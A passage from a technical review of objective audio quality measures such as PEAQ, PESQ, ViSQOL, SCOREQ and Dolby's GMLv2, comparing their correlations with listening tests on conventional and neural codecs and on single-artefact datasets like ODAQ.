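Both versions' predictions were off by more than 1.5 grades on two recordings of the same German male speaker. One recording had passed eight times through Layer II and the other five times through Dolby AC-2. The AC-2 recording was among the 52 the developers had received, so fitting the network to its grade did not remove the error.

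### Averages over several excerpts

In *Evaluation of the ITU-R Objective Audio Quality Measurement Method*, Treurniet and Soulodre (2000) used PEAQ to predict how several codecs had scored in a formal listening test. The predictions correlated well with listeners' ratings, and for each codec, the average prediction over excerpts was statistically indistinguishable from listeners' average rating. The listening test had used only a few critical excerpts, so they also ran PEAQ on a larger set, and each codec's average changed little. The evaluation was not independent, because Treurniet had helped to develop PEAQ and both worked at the Communications Research Centre.

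PEAQ plausibly predicts the average grade over several excerpts better than the grade for a single one. If its prediction for a single excerpt is typically off by 0.6 grades and the errors are independent, its average over nine excerpts will typically be off by only 0.2. Thiede and colleagues accordingly advise users to judge a device by its average over several excerpts, and not to expect a perfect prediction for each one. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary from excerpt to excerpt. If a codec produces an artefact that PEAQ gives too little weight in all music, the average will be off by about as much as the single grades.

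### Chains of codecs

Broadcasters had a practical use for PEAQ because a programme may pass through several codecs before it reaches the listener. Marston and Mason, two BBC engineers, described a trial by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in October 2005. The EBU group modelled a radio chain with five stages and found more than 50,000 possible combinations of codecs. They cut these to 39 likely ones and ran nine excerpts through each. After the engineers corrected timing drift from some hardware codecs, Radio France and the BBC both computed PEAQ grades, and their results agreed well.

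The group dropped the three chains with average ODGs between 0 and −1, assuming they were good enough for broadcasting. Five sites then ran listening tests on the other 36, using MUSHRA because the group expected poor quality. A plot of the listeners' scores against the ODGs showed a clear general trend. Marston and Mason call this a good correlation but give no coefficient.

Some of the scatter came from the listeners. Three chains went to all five sites, and the sites' average scores for them differed significantly. In one analysis of the listening data, a codec appeared to improve on the original. The group had used the ODGs to give every site an even spread of good and bad chains, so differences between sites could have added scatter but are unlikely to have created the trend.

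The trial supports using PEAQ to sort chains roughly by quality, but it cannot show that the ODG itself was right. A MUSHRA score of about 50, or "fair", corresponded to an ODG between "annoying" and "very annoying", and Marston and Mason warn against converting one scale to the other. No one listened to the three chains that PEAQ had rated best, so the trial did not test PEAQ's accuracy for small impairments, where the ITU most wants it to be accurate.

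### The ITU's own limits, and the age of the data

The ITU recommends PEAQ for eight uses, including developing codecs, monitoring broadcasts and finding difficult excerpts for listening tests, but says it is not generally a substitute for a formal listening test. It does not guarantee any particular correlation, and expects performance to vary with the type and severity of the fault. It also warns that a difference of a tenth of a grade between two ODGs may not be meaningful. The ITU tolerates larger errors in the middle and lower parts of the scale because users had asked for the greatest accuracy at high quality. Nobody has validated the method for synthetic test signals, because listeners can hardly grade them.

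The evidence behind the standard has not changed since the 1990s. The correlations in ITU (1998) reappear in ITU (2001) and the 2023 edition, which still lists ten databases from MPEG90 to CRC97. But some of the Advanced version's reference values have changed. For one coded saxophone recording, the correct ODG was −0.46 in ITU's first edition and is −1.30 in the current one, although the network's weights are the same apart from rounding, so it is unclear whether a program conforming to the current edition would reproduce the printed correlations for the Advanced version.

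The databases cover codecs such as MPEG Layer II, MP3, early AAC, MiniDisc and Dolby's AC-2 and AC-3, mostly at 64,000 to 384,000 bits per second. For codecs like these, the hidden recordings are good evidence that PEAQ, especially the Advanced version, follows listeners' opinions fairly closely. Finding out how it performs on codecs invented later requires new listening tests.

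## Listening tests on codecs made after the standard

PEAQ's network was trained on codecs of the 1990s, which shape their rounding noise so that the music masks it. In a neural codec, one trained network turns the recording into a short sequence of codes, and another generates sound from them. The result can be convincing even where its waveform differs from the original's, so a comparison of the two is harder to interpret. *Assessing Speech Quality Metrics for Evaluation of Neural Audio Codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025) lists irregular timing, invented sounds and unnatural changes of timbre among the artefacts. Neural codecs also run at much lower bit rates, often below 8,000 bits per second, whereas PEAQ's databases mostly start at 64,000.

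### Other objective measures

The ITU adopted Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) in 2001 for telephone networks and speech codecs. Like PEAQ, it is a full-reference measure that compares two recordings using a model of hearing, but its output resembles a MOS.

ViSQOL compares spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's energy over time and frequency. It divides the original's spectrogram into patches, finds the matching patch in the codec's output, and scores how similar the two are. ViSQOL was originally a speech measure. Hines, Gillen and colleagues (2015) adapted it to music in *ViSQOLAudio* by extending its frequency range and removing the step that discards passages without speech.

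SCOREQ is a neural network for speech that represents each recording as a point in an abstract space. According to *A Robust, Explainable, and Efficient Deep Metric for Speech and General Audio* (Schmidt, Delgado and Brendel, 2026), it is trained on three recordings at a time. If listeners gave the three a MOS of 4.0, 3.8 and 2.0, training moves the points until the 4.0 recording lies closer to the 3.8 one than to the 2.0 one. With a reference, SCOREQ's score is the distance between the points for the original and the codec's output, so lower is better. Without a reference, it estimates the MOS directly from the output's position.

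DNSMOS is a neural no-reference measure built to evaluate programs that remove noise from speech. *CFMDCTCodec* (2026) notes that DNSMOS estimates the MOS of speech sampled at 16 kHz. Its input therefore contains nothing above 8 kHz.

*Enhanced Generative Machine Listener* (Raj, KV and colleagues, 2025) presents GMLv2, a full-reference model from Dolby Laboratories trained on individual listeners' MUSHRA scores. The model passes the original and coded recordings through filters that imitate the inner ear, and a deep network then predicts the distribution of listeners' scores. Two numbers, α and β, describe the distribution, and its average is 100 × α / (α + β). If α is 8 and β is 2, the predicted average is 80 and the standard deviation is 12 points. If α is 80 and β is 20, the average is still 80 but the standard deviation is only 4, so listeners are predicted to agree more closely.

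### Four comparisons

Four comparisons provide most of the evidence on how these measures perform with newer codecs.

In 2014, audio enthusiasts held a public listening test of six encodings of 40 tracks. According to *Results of the public multiformat listening test (July 2014)*, 38 volunteers took part. A contributor to the HydrogenAudio forum later graded the files with GstPEAQ, the open-source program by Holters and Zölzer.

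*Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) reports two MUSHRA tests of six neural systems, one using 11 excerpts of clean speech and the other using 11 excerpts of speech with background sound.

Mack and colleagues, most of whom work at Cisco, tested 45 measures on 100 clean speech files. They processed each file with 12 neural codecs in 17 combinations of codec and bit rate. Their listeners used a variant of MUSHRA that presents one codec at a time, along with the original and an anchor.

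Raj and colleagues compared PEAQ, ViSQOL and their own model on eight test sets. Three come from the MPEG group's tests of its Unified Speech and Audio Codec (USAC), and those tests also include two older codecs. Two sets contain binaural sound, which gives headphone listeners a sense of space, and two contain audio from neural codecs. The last is ODAQ, a public dataset of 240 recordings with controlled faults such as missing treble or noise before a sharp sound.

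The table gives Pearson correlations at item level, ignoring the minus sign for SCOREQ.

| Comparison | Listeners | Data points | PEAQ | ViSQOL (audio mode) | PESQ | SCOREQ (with reference) | GMLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum analysis, 2014 test | 38 | 240 | 0.92 Basic, 0.94 Advanced | – | – | – | – |
| Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, speech | 11 | 66 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 | – |
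| Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, mixed audio | 17 | 66 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.87 | – |
| Mack and colleagues, speech | about 7 per file | 1,700 | – | – | 0.73 | 0.87 | – |
| Raj and colleagues, USAC-1 | 66 | 288 | 0.47 | 0.81 | – | – | 0.92 |
| USAC-2 | 44 | 240 | 0.42 | 0.77 | – | – | 0.93 |
| USAC-3 | 28 | 264 | 0.56 | 0.82 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Binaural-1 | 9 | 77 | 0.75 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.98 |
| Binaural-2 | 11 | 84 | 0.42 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.99 |
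| Neural codecs, mono | 12 | 84 | 0.34 | 0.89 | – | – | 0.97 |
| Neural codecs, stereo | 13 | 90 | 0.58 | 0.82 | – | – | 0.95 |
| ODAQ | 26 | 240 | 0.71 | 0.70 | – | – | 0.83 |

The 2014 test relied on volunteers. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla recruited listeners through crowdsourcing, as did the Cisco team. Such listeners can give usable averages. *Design Choices and Effective Evaluation of Modern Speech and Audio Codecs* (Pia, 2026) compared 34 crowdsourced listeners with 29 in a laboratory and found that the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93. Stricter screening left only 14 crowdsourced listeners but raised the correlation to 0.97. Before that screening, the crowdsourced listeners rated even the unprocessed original below 4 out of 5, so crowdsourced scores are safer for ranking codecs than for judging their absolute quality.

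### Conventional codecs and low-quality anchors

PEAQ did best on the 2014 test, where its correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 were higher than either version achieved on the ITU's hidden recordings. The test compared Opus, Apple's AAC encoder and Ogg Vorbis at about 96,000 bits per second with MP3 at a higher rate. These four averaged 4.65, 4.40, 4.24 and 4.24 on the scale from 1 to 5. The organisers also included two encodings by FAAC, an AAC encoder they knew to be inferior, as anchors. These averaged 2.65 and 1.19.

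The forum contributor suspected that this wide range of quality had raised the correlation, and the published ratings support the suspicion. A measure that gave every contender's file a 1 and every anchor's file a 0 would correlate at 0.91 with the listeners' scores over the 240 files, almost as well as the Basic version of PEAQ. A measure that also distinguished the two anchors, but gave all four contenders the same score, could reach 0.97. PEAQ's correlations therefore show that it can distinguish badly coded music from the rest, but they are weak evidence that it can predict whether listeners will prefer Opus or MP3.

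The contributor gave no correlation for the contenders alone, but observed that the Advanced version separated the better files more clearly than the Basic version. Schmidt and colleagues used recordings from the same test to evaluate the 2f-model, which computes its score from two PEAQ features. The model's Pearson correlation was 0.94 and its Spearman correlation was 0.86. The Spearman figure is probably a better guide to its performance on good codecs, because the anchors' very low scores affect it less.

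PEAQ may also have been at a slight disadvantage because the contributor had decoded the compressed files again without checking their alignment, and PEAQ tolerates an offset of only 24 samples. Another forum member pointed out that the organisers had removed delays of more than 1,000 samples from the AAC and MP3 files before the listening test.

Including anchors does not always raise PEAQ's correlation with listener scores. Hines and colleagues had ten listeners grade 12 music excerpts in ten versions. Seven were MP3, AAC and Opus encodings, one was the hidden reference, and two were the usual MUSHRA anchors, which have the treble filtered out. Listeners rated the anchors far below even AAC at 24,000 bits per second, but all the objective measures scored them too high. Removing the anchors raised the Spearman correlation between average PEAQ and listener scores from 0.56 to 0.98 for PEAQ's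 Basic version and from 0.67 to 0.93 for the Advanced version.

The published table appears to mislabel the Advanced figures, giving 0.93 as Pearson's coefficient and 0.474 as Kendall's. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so without ties Kendall's coefficient must be a multiple of 1/14, which 0.474 is not. The three values are consistent if 0.474 is Pearson's coefficient, 0.93 is Spearman's and 0.86 is Kendall's. If so, Basic and Advanced PEAQ both ranked the remaining eight versions almost perfectly, but their Pearson correlations were below 0.5.

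How anchors affect PEAQ's correlation with listener scores depends on what is wrong with them. Anchors encoded with FAAC have the kind of coding artefacts that PEAQ was trained to penalise. Filtered anchors mainly lack treble, and PEAQ penalises missing treble less than listeners do.

Hines and colleagues also found large errors on single excerpts. For AAC at 256,000 bits per second, which listeners could barely tell from the original, PEAQ gave four excerpts grades between 0 and −1 and another six between −3 and −4. An engineer who tested only one of those six with PEAQ would have wrongly concluded that the encoding was annoying to listen to.

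### Six neural systems

Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's six systems include three ways of turning the same kind of code into sound. EnCodec is a neural codec with its own decoder, and Vocos and Multi-Band Diffusion (MBD) are vocoders, programs that generate sound from EnCodec's codes. The other three are the neural codecs DAC, SNAC and Mimi. Some of the average scores are:

| System | PEAQ, speech | SCOREQ distance, speech | PEAQ, mixed audio | PESQ, mixed audio |
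|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | −2.34 | 0.11 | −2.39 | 3.61 |
| Vocos | −3.34 | 0.17 | −3.48 | 2.14 |
| Mimi | −3.41 | 0.25 | −3.53 | 2.45 |
| SNAC | −3.07 | 0.31 | −3.08 | 1.91 |
| EnCodec | −3.42 | 0.34 | −3.44 | 2.44 |
| MBD | −3.01 | 0.88 | −3.35 | 1.57 |

PEAQ's worst error on speech is ranking MBD second. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla report that MBD did much worse than they had expected, probably because of audible spatial artefacts. SCOREQ rates MBD far below the other five, and listeners very likely did too, since SCOREQ's scores correlate with theirs at 0.94. PEAQ also barely distinguishes Vocos from EnCodec on speech, although listeners clearly preferred Vocos. Its grades for the two differ by 0.08, and the ITU warns that even a difference of 0.1 may not be meaningful.

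PEAQ correctly ranks DAC first but grades it too severely. It gives DAC an average of −2.34, between "slightly annoying" and "annoying", although experienced participants sometimes could not tell DAC from the original on speech.

DAC probably also explains why PEAQ's Pearson correlation on mixed audio is as high as 0.58. DAC's PEAQ grade is 0.69 better than the next system's, while the other five systems' grades are within 0.45 of one another. Kendall's coefficient, which ignores the size of these gaps, is −0.045 for PEAQ and 0.70 for PESQ, so PEAQ ordered pairs of recordings no better than chance.

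The other five systems' grades lie near the bottom of PEAQ's scale, where the S-shaped mapping compresses differences and the ITU allows larger errors. The features still contain some information, however, since the 2f-model reached 0.84 on speech and 0.82 on mixed audio.

Even the signal-to-noise ratio, which takes no account of masking, did better than PEAQ, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.77.

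The test is small. If its 66 data points on speech were independent, the 95% confidence interval for PEAQ's correlation would run from about −0.10 to 0.37. Six systems are also weak evidence about neural codecs in general. But the interval is far below the correlations of PESQ and SCOREQ, so PEAQ's poor result on this material is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result applies only to the Basic version of PEAQ, whose grades can differ sharply from those of the Advanced version. In *Evaluation of Audio Compression Codecs* (2025), the Basic version gave MP3 and AAC an average grade of about −3.7, while the Advanced version gave them grades near 0. That comparison included no listening test, so it doesn't show which version was right.

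### Why PESQ's correlation varies

PESQ, a 2001 measure of telephone speech quality, did surprisingly well in Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's tests, where its correlations with listener scores were 0.89 and 0.90. The correlation was only 0.73 in Mack and colleagues' larger test.

The choice of systems probably accounts for much of the difference. In Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's test, listeners liked DAC best, and MBD did very badly. On speech, DAC scored 3.90 on PESQ and MBD scored 1.82, while the other four systems scored between 2.56 and 3.27. A measure that places the two extremes correctly can have a high Pearson correlation even if it makes mistakes in the middle. This also helps the signal-to-noise ratio, which puts DAC first and MBD last. In Mack and colleagues' test, by contrast, measures that compare waveforms were among the weakest of the 45.

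With 17 conditions, a measure has to distinguish many codecs of intermediate quality. PESQ gave nearly equal scores to a group of codecs that listeners rated up to about 35 MUSHRA points apart, which is nearly two of the scale's five bands. For the neural measure SHEET-SSQA, which did best in this respect, the gap was about 10 points.

PESQ also tends to undervalue neural codecs. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, tested 40 speech excerpts with three conventional and three neural conditions. PESQ's correlation with listener scores was 0.79 for the conventional codecs and 0.58 for the neural ones. It was 0.69 for all six conditions together, because PESQ scored neural codecs below conventional codecs that listeners rated as equal to them. SCOREQ's correlation was close to 0.8 in all three cases.

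Lanzendörfer and Grötschla tested six systems, all neural, so this bias would not affect the correlation if it were equally large for each of them. It does distort results when a test mixes conventional and neural codecs. It could also have lowered PESQ's correlation in Mack and colleagues' test, where the 12 codecs differ widely in design and bit rate, if PESQ undervalues some neural designs more than others.

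Noise in the listeners' scores may explain part of the drop. Mack and colleagues had about seven votes per file, compared with 11 in Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's speech test. Averaging fewer votes gives noisier scores, which lowers the highest correlation any measure can reach. SCOREQ's correlation on clean speech was also lower in the larger test, 0.87 instead of 0.94. But PESQ's correlation fell by more than twice as much, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

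PESQ is therefore useful for detecting large quality differences among speech codecs of one type. It is not reliable enough for choosing between two codecs of similar quality, or for deciding whether a neural codec sounds better than a conventional one.

### No-reference measures

Several no-reference measures did well in Mack and colleagues' test. UTMOS, a neural estimator of MOS, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with listener scores, and SCOREQ without a reference reached 0.81. Both did better than PESQ, which uses the original for comparison.

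Above about 75 MUSHRA points, the no-reference measures gave almost constant scores, although listeners still graded the codecs differently. PESQ's scores kept rising with the listeners' scores, and the distance that SCOREQ computes when it has a reference kept falling. The near-constant scores barely affect a Pearson correlation calculated over the whole range of quality, but they create many near-ties among the best codecs. As a result, the Spearman and Kendall coefficients of UTMOS and no-reference SCOREQ were much lower than their Pearson coefficients.

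Mack and colleagues suggest that the training data cause the saturation. Developers usually train these measures on tests in which people hear one recording at a time and rate it with a whole number from 1 to 5. If two codecs are both very good, most people will give both a 5, even if they could hear a difference in a direct comparison. The scores then contain little information about that difference for training the measure.

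Mack and colleagues also raise the possibility that the best codecs do not differ in quality. MUSHRA listeners and full-reference measures both compare the output with the original, so they may give lower scores to speech that sounds different but no worse. If so, the equal scores these codecs get from no-reference measures could be correct. Someone who wants a faithful copy should still count every audible change, but such changes may not matter to someone who only wants pleasant speech.

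DNSMOS also failed to predict listener scores for speech with background sound. In Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's test, its correlation with those scores was 0.68 for clean speech but −0.07 with background sound. Its average for DAC fell from 3.88 to 2.66, and the averages for all six systems were between 2.59 and 2.77. A plausible reason is that DNSMOS, which doesn't use the original recording, marks down background sound as noise that a good program should have removed.

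Schmidt and colleagues found an even larger failure in SCOREQ. Without a reference, it was the best of five measures on speech, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.94, but its correlation was only 0.06 on the mostly musical recordings of the 2014 test. With the original available, it reached 0.70. SCOREQ had been trained to recognize good speech, which was of little use for music. Measuring the distance to the original depends less on the type of material, which probably explains why it transferred better.

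### Dolby's test sets

Dolby's model, GMLv2, had the strongest correlations with listener scores, beating PEAQ and ViSQOL on all eight of Raj and colleagues' test sets. Its lowest correlation was 0.83, while PEAQ's highest was 0.75.

Raj and colleagues work for Dolby and were evaluating their own model, GMLv2. The training data come mostly from Dolby's listening tests, including tests of its AC-4 codec. The two neural test sets also come from in-house listening tests, and they contain DAC, EnCodec and MDCTNet, which also appear in the training data. High correlations on these sets are therefore weaker evidence of how well GMLv2 judges codecs with new kinds of artefact than of how well it judges familiar ones.

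Familiarity with neural codecs cannot explain all of GMLv2's lead over PEAQ. Raj and colleagues also tested an older version of the model, which Dolby had trained without neural codecs. It scored 0.95 on the mono neural set and 0.87 on the stereo one, compared with 0.34 and 0.58 for PEAQ. On ODAQ, however, the older version scored 0.71, the same as PEAQ, and GMLv2 scored 0.83, its weakest result. ODAQ's makers produced its faults deliberately and one at a time, so a model trained on complete codecs may have had few similar examples in its training data.

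A correlation can rise only slightly even when predictions become much more accurate. Over all eight sets combined, the older version had a correlation of 0.92 and GMLv2 had one of 0.95. But the share of predictions outside the 95% confidence interval of the listeners' average fell from 57% with the older version to 10% with GMLv2. This is a great improvement for someone who needs to know whether a codec will score 70 or 80.

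ViSQOL's results vary more between studies than Raj and colleagues' figures suggest. It reached 0.89 and 0.82 on their neural sets, but only 0.30 on the neural codecs in Lechler and colleagues' speech test. In *Zimtohrli* (2025), which presents a competing measure, ViSQOL's audio mode averaged 0.48 over several datasets, including one of emotional speech.

A possible explanation is that the data points may include recordings other than codec outputs. Dolby's mono neural set has 12 excerpts and four coded versions of each, which makes 48 recordings, but Raj and colleagues count 84 data points. The stereo set has 15 excerpts and three coded versions of each, which makes 45, but they count 90. Both totals fit if each excerpt also contributes a hidden reference and two anchors, in which case half of the stereo data points are not codec outputs. Any full-reference measure should give an exact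 copy of the original its best score, and listeners also rate the hidden reference near 100, so the hidden references can raise a correlation without testing whether a measure can judge codecs.

PEAQ did poorly even with this help. The anchors may have hurt it, as they did in Hines and colleagues' test, but the network that combines its features could also explain its low correlations. In *Ensemble-Based Perceptual Audio Quality Assessment with Confidence Intervals*, Delgado, Brendel and colleagues (2026) fitted a new mapping to the Basic version's 11 features. It reached a correlation of 0.93 on USAC-1, compared with 0.47 for PEAQ's own grade.

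## Experiments that locate the cause of PEAQ's errors

The success of newly fitted mappings suggests that PEAQ's original network causes many of its errors on recent codecs. Two kinds of experiment test this more directly. In one, researchers keep PEAQ's features and change only the method of combining them. In the other, listeners grade recordings that each contain a single kind of artefact, so a wrong prediction by PEAQ points to a particular weakness.

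### New mappings for old features

*Can we still use PEAQ?* takes the first approach, using the Advanced version of PEAQ and MPEG's first USAC listening test. The test has 27 excerpts, nine each of speech, music and a mixture of the two. Sixty-two listeners graded 12 versions of each excerpt, which gives 324 data points. Most of the versions came from three codecs at 8,000 to 24,000 bits per second, and two were low-pass anchors.

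PEAQ's own outputs, the ODG and the distortion index, both had correlations of about 0.65 with listeners' scores. The researchers then replaced the mapping. They picked 80% of the data points at random, fitted a new mapping to them, and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this 2,000 times with different random selections and averaged the correlations on the test points. The last column includes the mixed excerpts:

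| Input to the new mapping | Music | Speech | All excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAQ's distortion index | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Loudness of added noise | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Loudness of missing components | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Linear distortion | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| These three loudness features together | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| All five MOVs of the Advanced version | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
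| ViSQOL's similarity score | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

For these codecs, PEAQ's original network clearly weighted the features wrongly. A new mapping from the distortion index, which can correct the shape of the scale but not the weights, reached a correlation of 0.72 with listeners' scores, explaining about 52% of their variation. A new mapping from all five model output variables (MOVs) reached 0.91, or about 83%. Linear distortion is one of the five MOVs that the index combines, yet it predicted the scores better by itself than the index did.

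The 0.91 is probably too high for new material, because the training and test points came from the same listening test. The researchers split the data by recording, not by excerpt or codec, so for each test recording, the training data included about nine of the other eleven versions of the same excerpt and many other outputs of the same codec. The 95% confidence intervals, at most 0.01 on either side, show that 2,000 repetitions were enough for a stable average, but they don't account for differences across other codecs or listeners.

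In *Towards Improved Objective Perceptual Audio Quality Assessment*, Delgado and Herre (2024) trained a new mapping, a network of the Advanced version's design, on the same USAC test and applied it to seven tests not used in training. The network's output correlated strongly with listeners' scores on the USAC test but did not consistently predict scores on the others. The network may have learned peculiarities of a small training set, or perhaps no fixed set of weights suits all recordings.

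### Different weights for speech and music

The results for speech and music support the second explanation. The loudness of added noise correlated at 0.90 with listeners' scores for speech, but only 0.56 for music. The loudness of missing components correlated at about 0.75 for both. It was therefore the better predictor for music, although the standard gives it only half the weight of added noise. Delgado and Herre suggest that listeners are more critical of lost treble in music, which often has a wider frequency range than speech.

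Their own model, PEAQ-CSM+, adjusts the weights of PEAQ's features to suit the content. To build it, they measured, for each excerpt, how closely each feature followed listeners' scores across the codec versions. They then correlated this figure with a classifier's estimate of how speech-like the excerpt was. The more speech-like an excerpt, the less closely linear distortion followed the scores (a correlation of −0.92) and the more closely noise loudness did (0.80). The model therefore gives noise loudness more weight in speech and linear distortion more weight in music. It also estimates whether listeners will hear a distortion as a separate sound, and whether the music is complex enough to distract them from it.

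PEAQ-CSM+ did better than the fixed mappings on all seven unseen tests. Information about the content was not enough to achieve this, since a general-purpose network with the same three content measures as extra inputs still gave unsatisfactory predictions. In PEAQ-CSM+, these measures can only adjust the weights of the other features. Delgado and Herre attribute the improvement to this restriction, which they say also reduces the number of parameters. But PEAQ-CSM+ has more parameters than the general-purpose network (59 versus 51), so the model's structure probably matters more than its size.

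All the measures in the comparison, including PEAQ-CSM+, correlated weakly with listener scores on a test of codecs that rebuild stereo sound from a few stored parameters. PEAQ has no model of how people locate sounds in space, and changing its weights cannot add one.

PEAQ's errors therefore come from both its old weights and its missing features. Its existing features contain much of the information needed to predict listeners' scores for newer codecs, but the old weights leave a large part of it unused. PEAQ also lacks features that describe a recording's content and stereo image.

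### The 2f-model and the choice of application

The 2f-model shows how much two of PEAQ's features can predict with a different mapping. It was developed for source separation, in which a program extracts one voice or instrument from a mixture. AudioLabs Erlangen's *2019 WASPAA SEBASS* gives a version of the formula:

score = 56.1345 / (1 + (0.0282 × AvgModDiff1 + 0.8628)²) − 27.1451 × ADB + 86.3515

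AvgModDiff1 measures changes in modulation, and ADB measures the size of the noticeable distortions. Together they give an estimated MUSHRA score, limited to between 0 and 100. If AvgModDiff1 is 20 and ADB is 1, the score is 78, or "good". If they rise to 60 and 2, the score falls to 40, on the border between "poor" and "fair".

The formula has five fitted constants, whereas the Basic version's network has 40. The constants depend on the program that computes the features. AudioLabs Erlangen found that its own implementation of PEAQ and publicly available ones gave different feature values, and that the differences noticeably changed the 2f-model's scores. It therefore published the constants above for use with Kabal's program.

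Torcoli, Kastner and Herre's *Objective Measures of Perceptual Audio Quality Reviewed* (2021) compared the 2f-model with many other measures on seven listening tests of audio coding and seven of source separation. The 2f-model correlated best with listener scores in both fields, averaging 0.90 for coding and 0.86 for separation. Its developers had calibrated it on separated sources, so the coding tests showed whether it could transfer to another field. Two of the three researchers had also developed the model, but its good results in Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's tests give it some independent support.

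The grade from PEAQ's Basic version correlated well with listener scores only on the coding tests. Even there, each of the four PEAQ features tested separately had a higher average correlation than the grade.

Other measures also depended on their training data. PEASS, trained on ratings of separated sources, predicted overall quality well only in two tests that used the recordings from its training. A neural network designed to imitate PESQ without a reference had matched PESQ at 0.97 in its developers' tests of speech codecs, but it failed to imitate PESQ in any of the coding tests, which include music and other kinds of distortion.

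A measure's intended use does not reliably predict where it works. PESQ, which was designed for telephone speech, had correlations with listener scores between 0.72 and 0.77 in both audio coding and source separation. Its successor, POLQA, did better on source separation than on audio coding. Torcoli and colleagues conclude that a measure needs both a sound model of hearing and varied training data to work across applications. Their evidence does not extend to very small impairments, because all 14 listening tests used MUSHRA or a similar method and covered a wide range of quality.

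### One artefact at a time

Real codecs usually produce several artefacts at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a measure has misjudged. Researchers at Fraunhofer IIS, a German audio laboratory, therefore made recordings with one artefact each, at five levels of quality. They used eight musical excerpts per artefact, and 16 listeners graded the results. The artefacts were:

- **Missing treble:** a filter removes everything above a chosen frequency.
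- **Pre-echoes:** noise spreads into the quiet before a sharp sound.
- **Spectral holes:** parts of the spectrum vanish at random moments, which sounds like warbling.
- **Tonality mismatch:** a copy of the lower part of the spectrum replaces the treble, so tones may appear where the original had noise.
- **Unmasked noise:** noise with the same overall spectrum replaces the treble, including any tones in it.

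The last two imitate a poorly tuned parametric codec. A parametric codec stores a short description of part of the sound, such as how much energy the treble contains, and the decoder makes new sound that fits the description.

Torcoli and Dick (2018), in *Comparing the Effect of Audio Coding Artifacts on Objective Quality Measures*, compared 11 measures with these ratings. Some had correlations above 0.90 for particular artefacts, but none was reliable for the parametric ones. Torcoli and Dick recommend such measures for developing a single algorithm but consider listening tests irreplaceable, especially for comparing codecs with different artefacts. When a test contains only one artefact, a measure mainly has to detect increases in it. Comparing two codecs may require ranking strong warbling against a moderate loss of treble, and that ranking depends on the weights in the measure's mapping.

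On the same ratings, the 2f-model's correlation for tonality mismatch was only 0.65, while PEAQ's grade and the noise-to-mask ratio both exceeded 0.80. For unmasked noise, only the noise-to-mask ratio exceeded 0.80. The 2f-model's two features therefore miss something that PEAQ's other features capture. The model does well on average partly because few of the 14 tests depend heavily on what it leaves out.

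The Fraunhofer team could not publish those recordings for copyright reasons, so researchers later made ODAQ, the public dataset that Raj and colleagues also used. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes the enlarged version, which has the same five artefacts plus faults from programs that separate dialogue from background sound. Each of 42 listeners graded 240 recordings, giving 10,080 scores.

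Dick and colleagues calculated nine measures' correlations with listener scores separately for each type of processing, then averaged each measure's correlations. The measures that correlated best contained a model of hearing, and their developers had checked them on several kinds of signal. Some of the others correlated poorly, possibly because they were designed for different applications or did not account for how hearing works.

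ODAQ also shows that the same processing can degrade some recordings much more than others. At identical pre-echo settings, listeners graded two full music mixes about 20 MUSHRA points higher than solo castanets and hand claps. Other instruments in the mixes helped to mask the noise before each beat. Replacing treble with noise also degraded the mixes less, because they had few distinct high tones.

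Listeners' grades depend on the timing of noise as well as its strength. Three of the five pre-echo settings used the same noise-to-mask ratio and differed only in the codec's block length, which ranged from 1,024 to 4,096 samples, or 21 to 85 milliseconds. The grades differed substantially, because noise that starts earlier is harder to mask and may sound like a separate event. PEAQ's Basic version cannot resolve when noise occurs within a 43-millisecond frame.

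### Two kinds of stereo distortion in one trial

Delgado, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Perceptual Audio Quality Measurement on Stereo Processing*, used an extension of ODAQ to study stereo processing. A codec can process the left and right channels separately, or it can process a mid signal (the average of the two channels) and a side signal (half their difference). The researchers added quantization noise or spectral holes with each method, and 16 students graded the results. In some trials, all the processed versions used the same method. Mixed trials contained two versions made with each method.

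When all versions used the same method, many measures had correlations above 0.9. When trials mixed methods, the average correlation was only 0.44. Delgado and colleagues suggest that listeners may grade the same recording differently depending on what they hear beside it, which a measure that compares only one recording with its original cannot predict.

The measures could also be at fault. Suppose a measure correctly ranks the left-right versions against each other, and does the same for the mid-side versions, but scores all mid-side versions too low. Its correlation with listeners' grades will be high in the uniform trials and low in the mixed ones, even if the listeners are perfectly consistent. Comparing listeners' grades for identical recordings in both kinds of trial would help separate the two explanations.

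The noise-to-mask ratio had done best in earlier work with ODAQ, but it failed badly on dialogue that came from only one channel when the codec added noise to the mid and side signals. If a voice is only in the left channel, half of it is in the mid signal, and the codec adds a matching amount of noise there. After decoding, that noise reaches both channels, but the right channel has no voice to mask it. If the ratio is −6 dB on the left and +20 dB on the right, the average is +7 dB, which suggests clearly audible noise. Listeners heard much less damage than the ratio implied. When the codec added noise to the left and right channels separately, the ratio predicted listeners' grades for the same dialogue well.

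Adding an explicit model of spatial hearing to the measures rarely improved them and sometimes made them worse. The researchers think that listeners cared more about changes in tone and noise than about changes in position, and that nobody has yet found a good way to combine the two in one score.

### Sound that differs without sounding worse

Parametric codecs are hard for full-reference measures to assess because the decoder generates new sound in place of the original. Delgado and Herre write that this makes PEAQ's features noisy, no matter how much the ear model smooths the signals. Neural codecs can generate the whole recording this way.

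Suppose the decoder replaces a hissing sound, such as a cymbal, with new random noise that has the same spectrum and loudness. A listener may be unable to hear the change, but the two waveforms are unrelated, so their difference has twice the power of the original hiss. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore −3 dB, which would normally indicate severe distortion.

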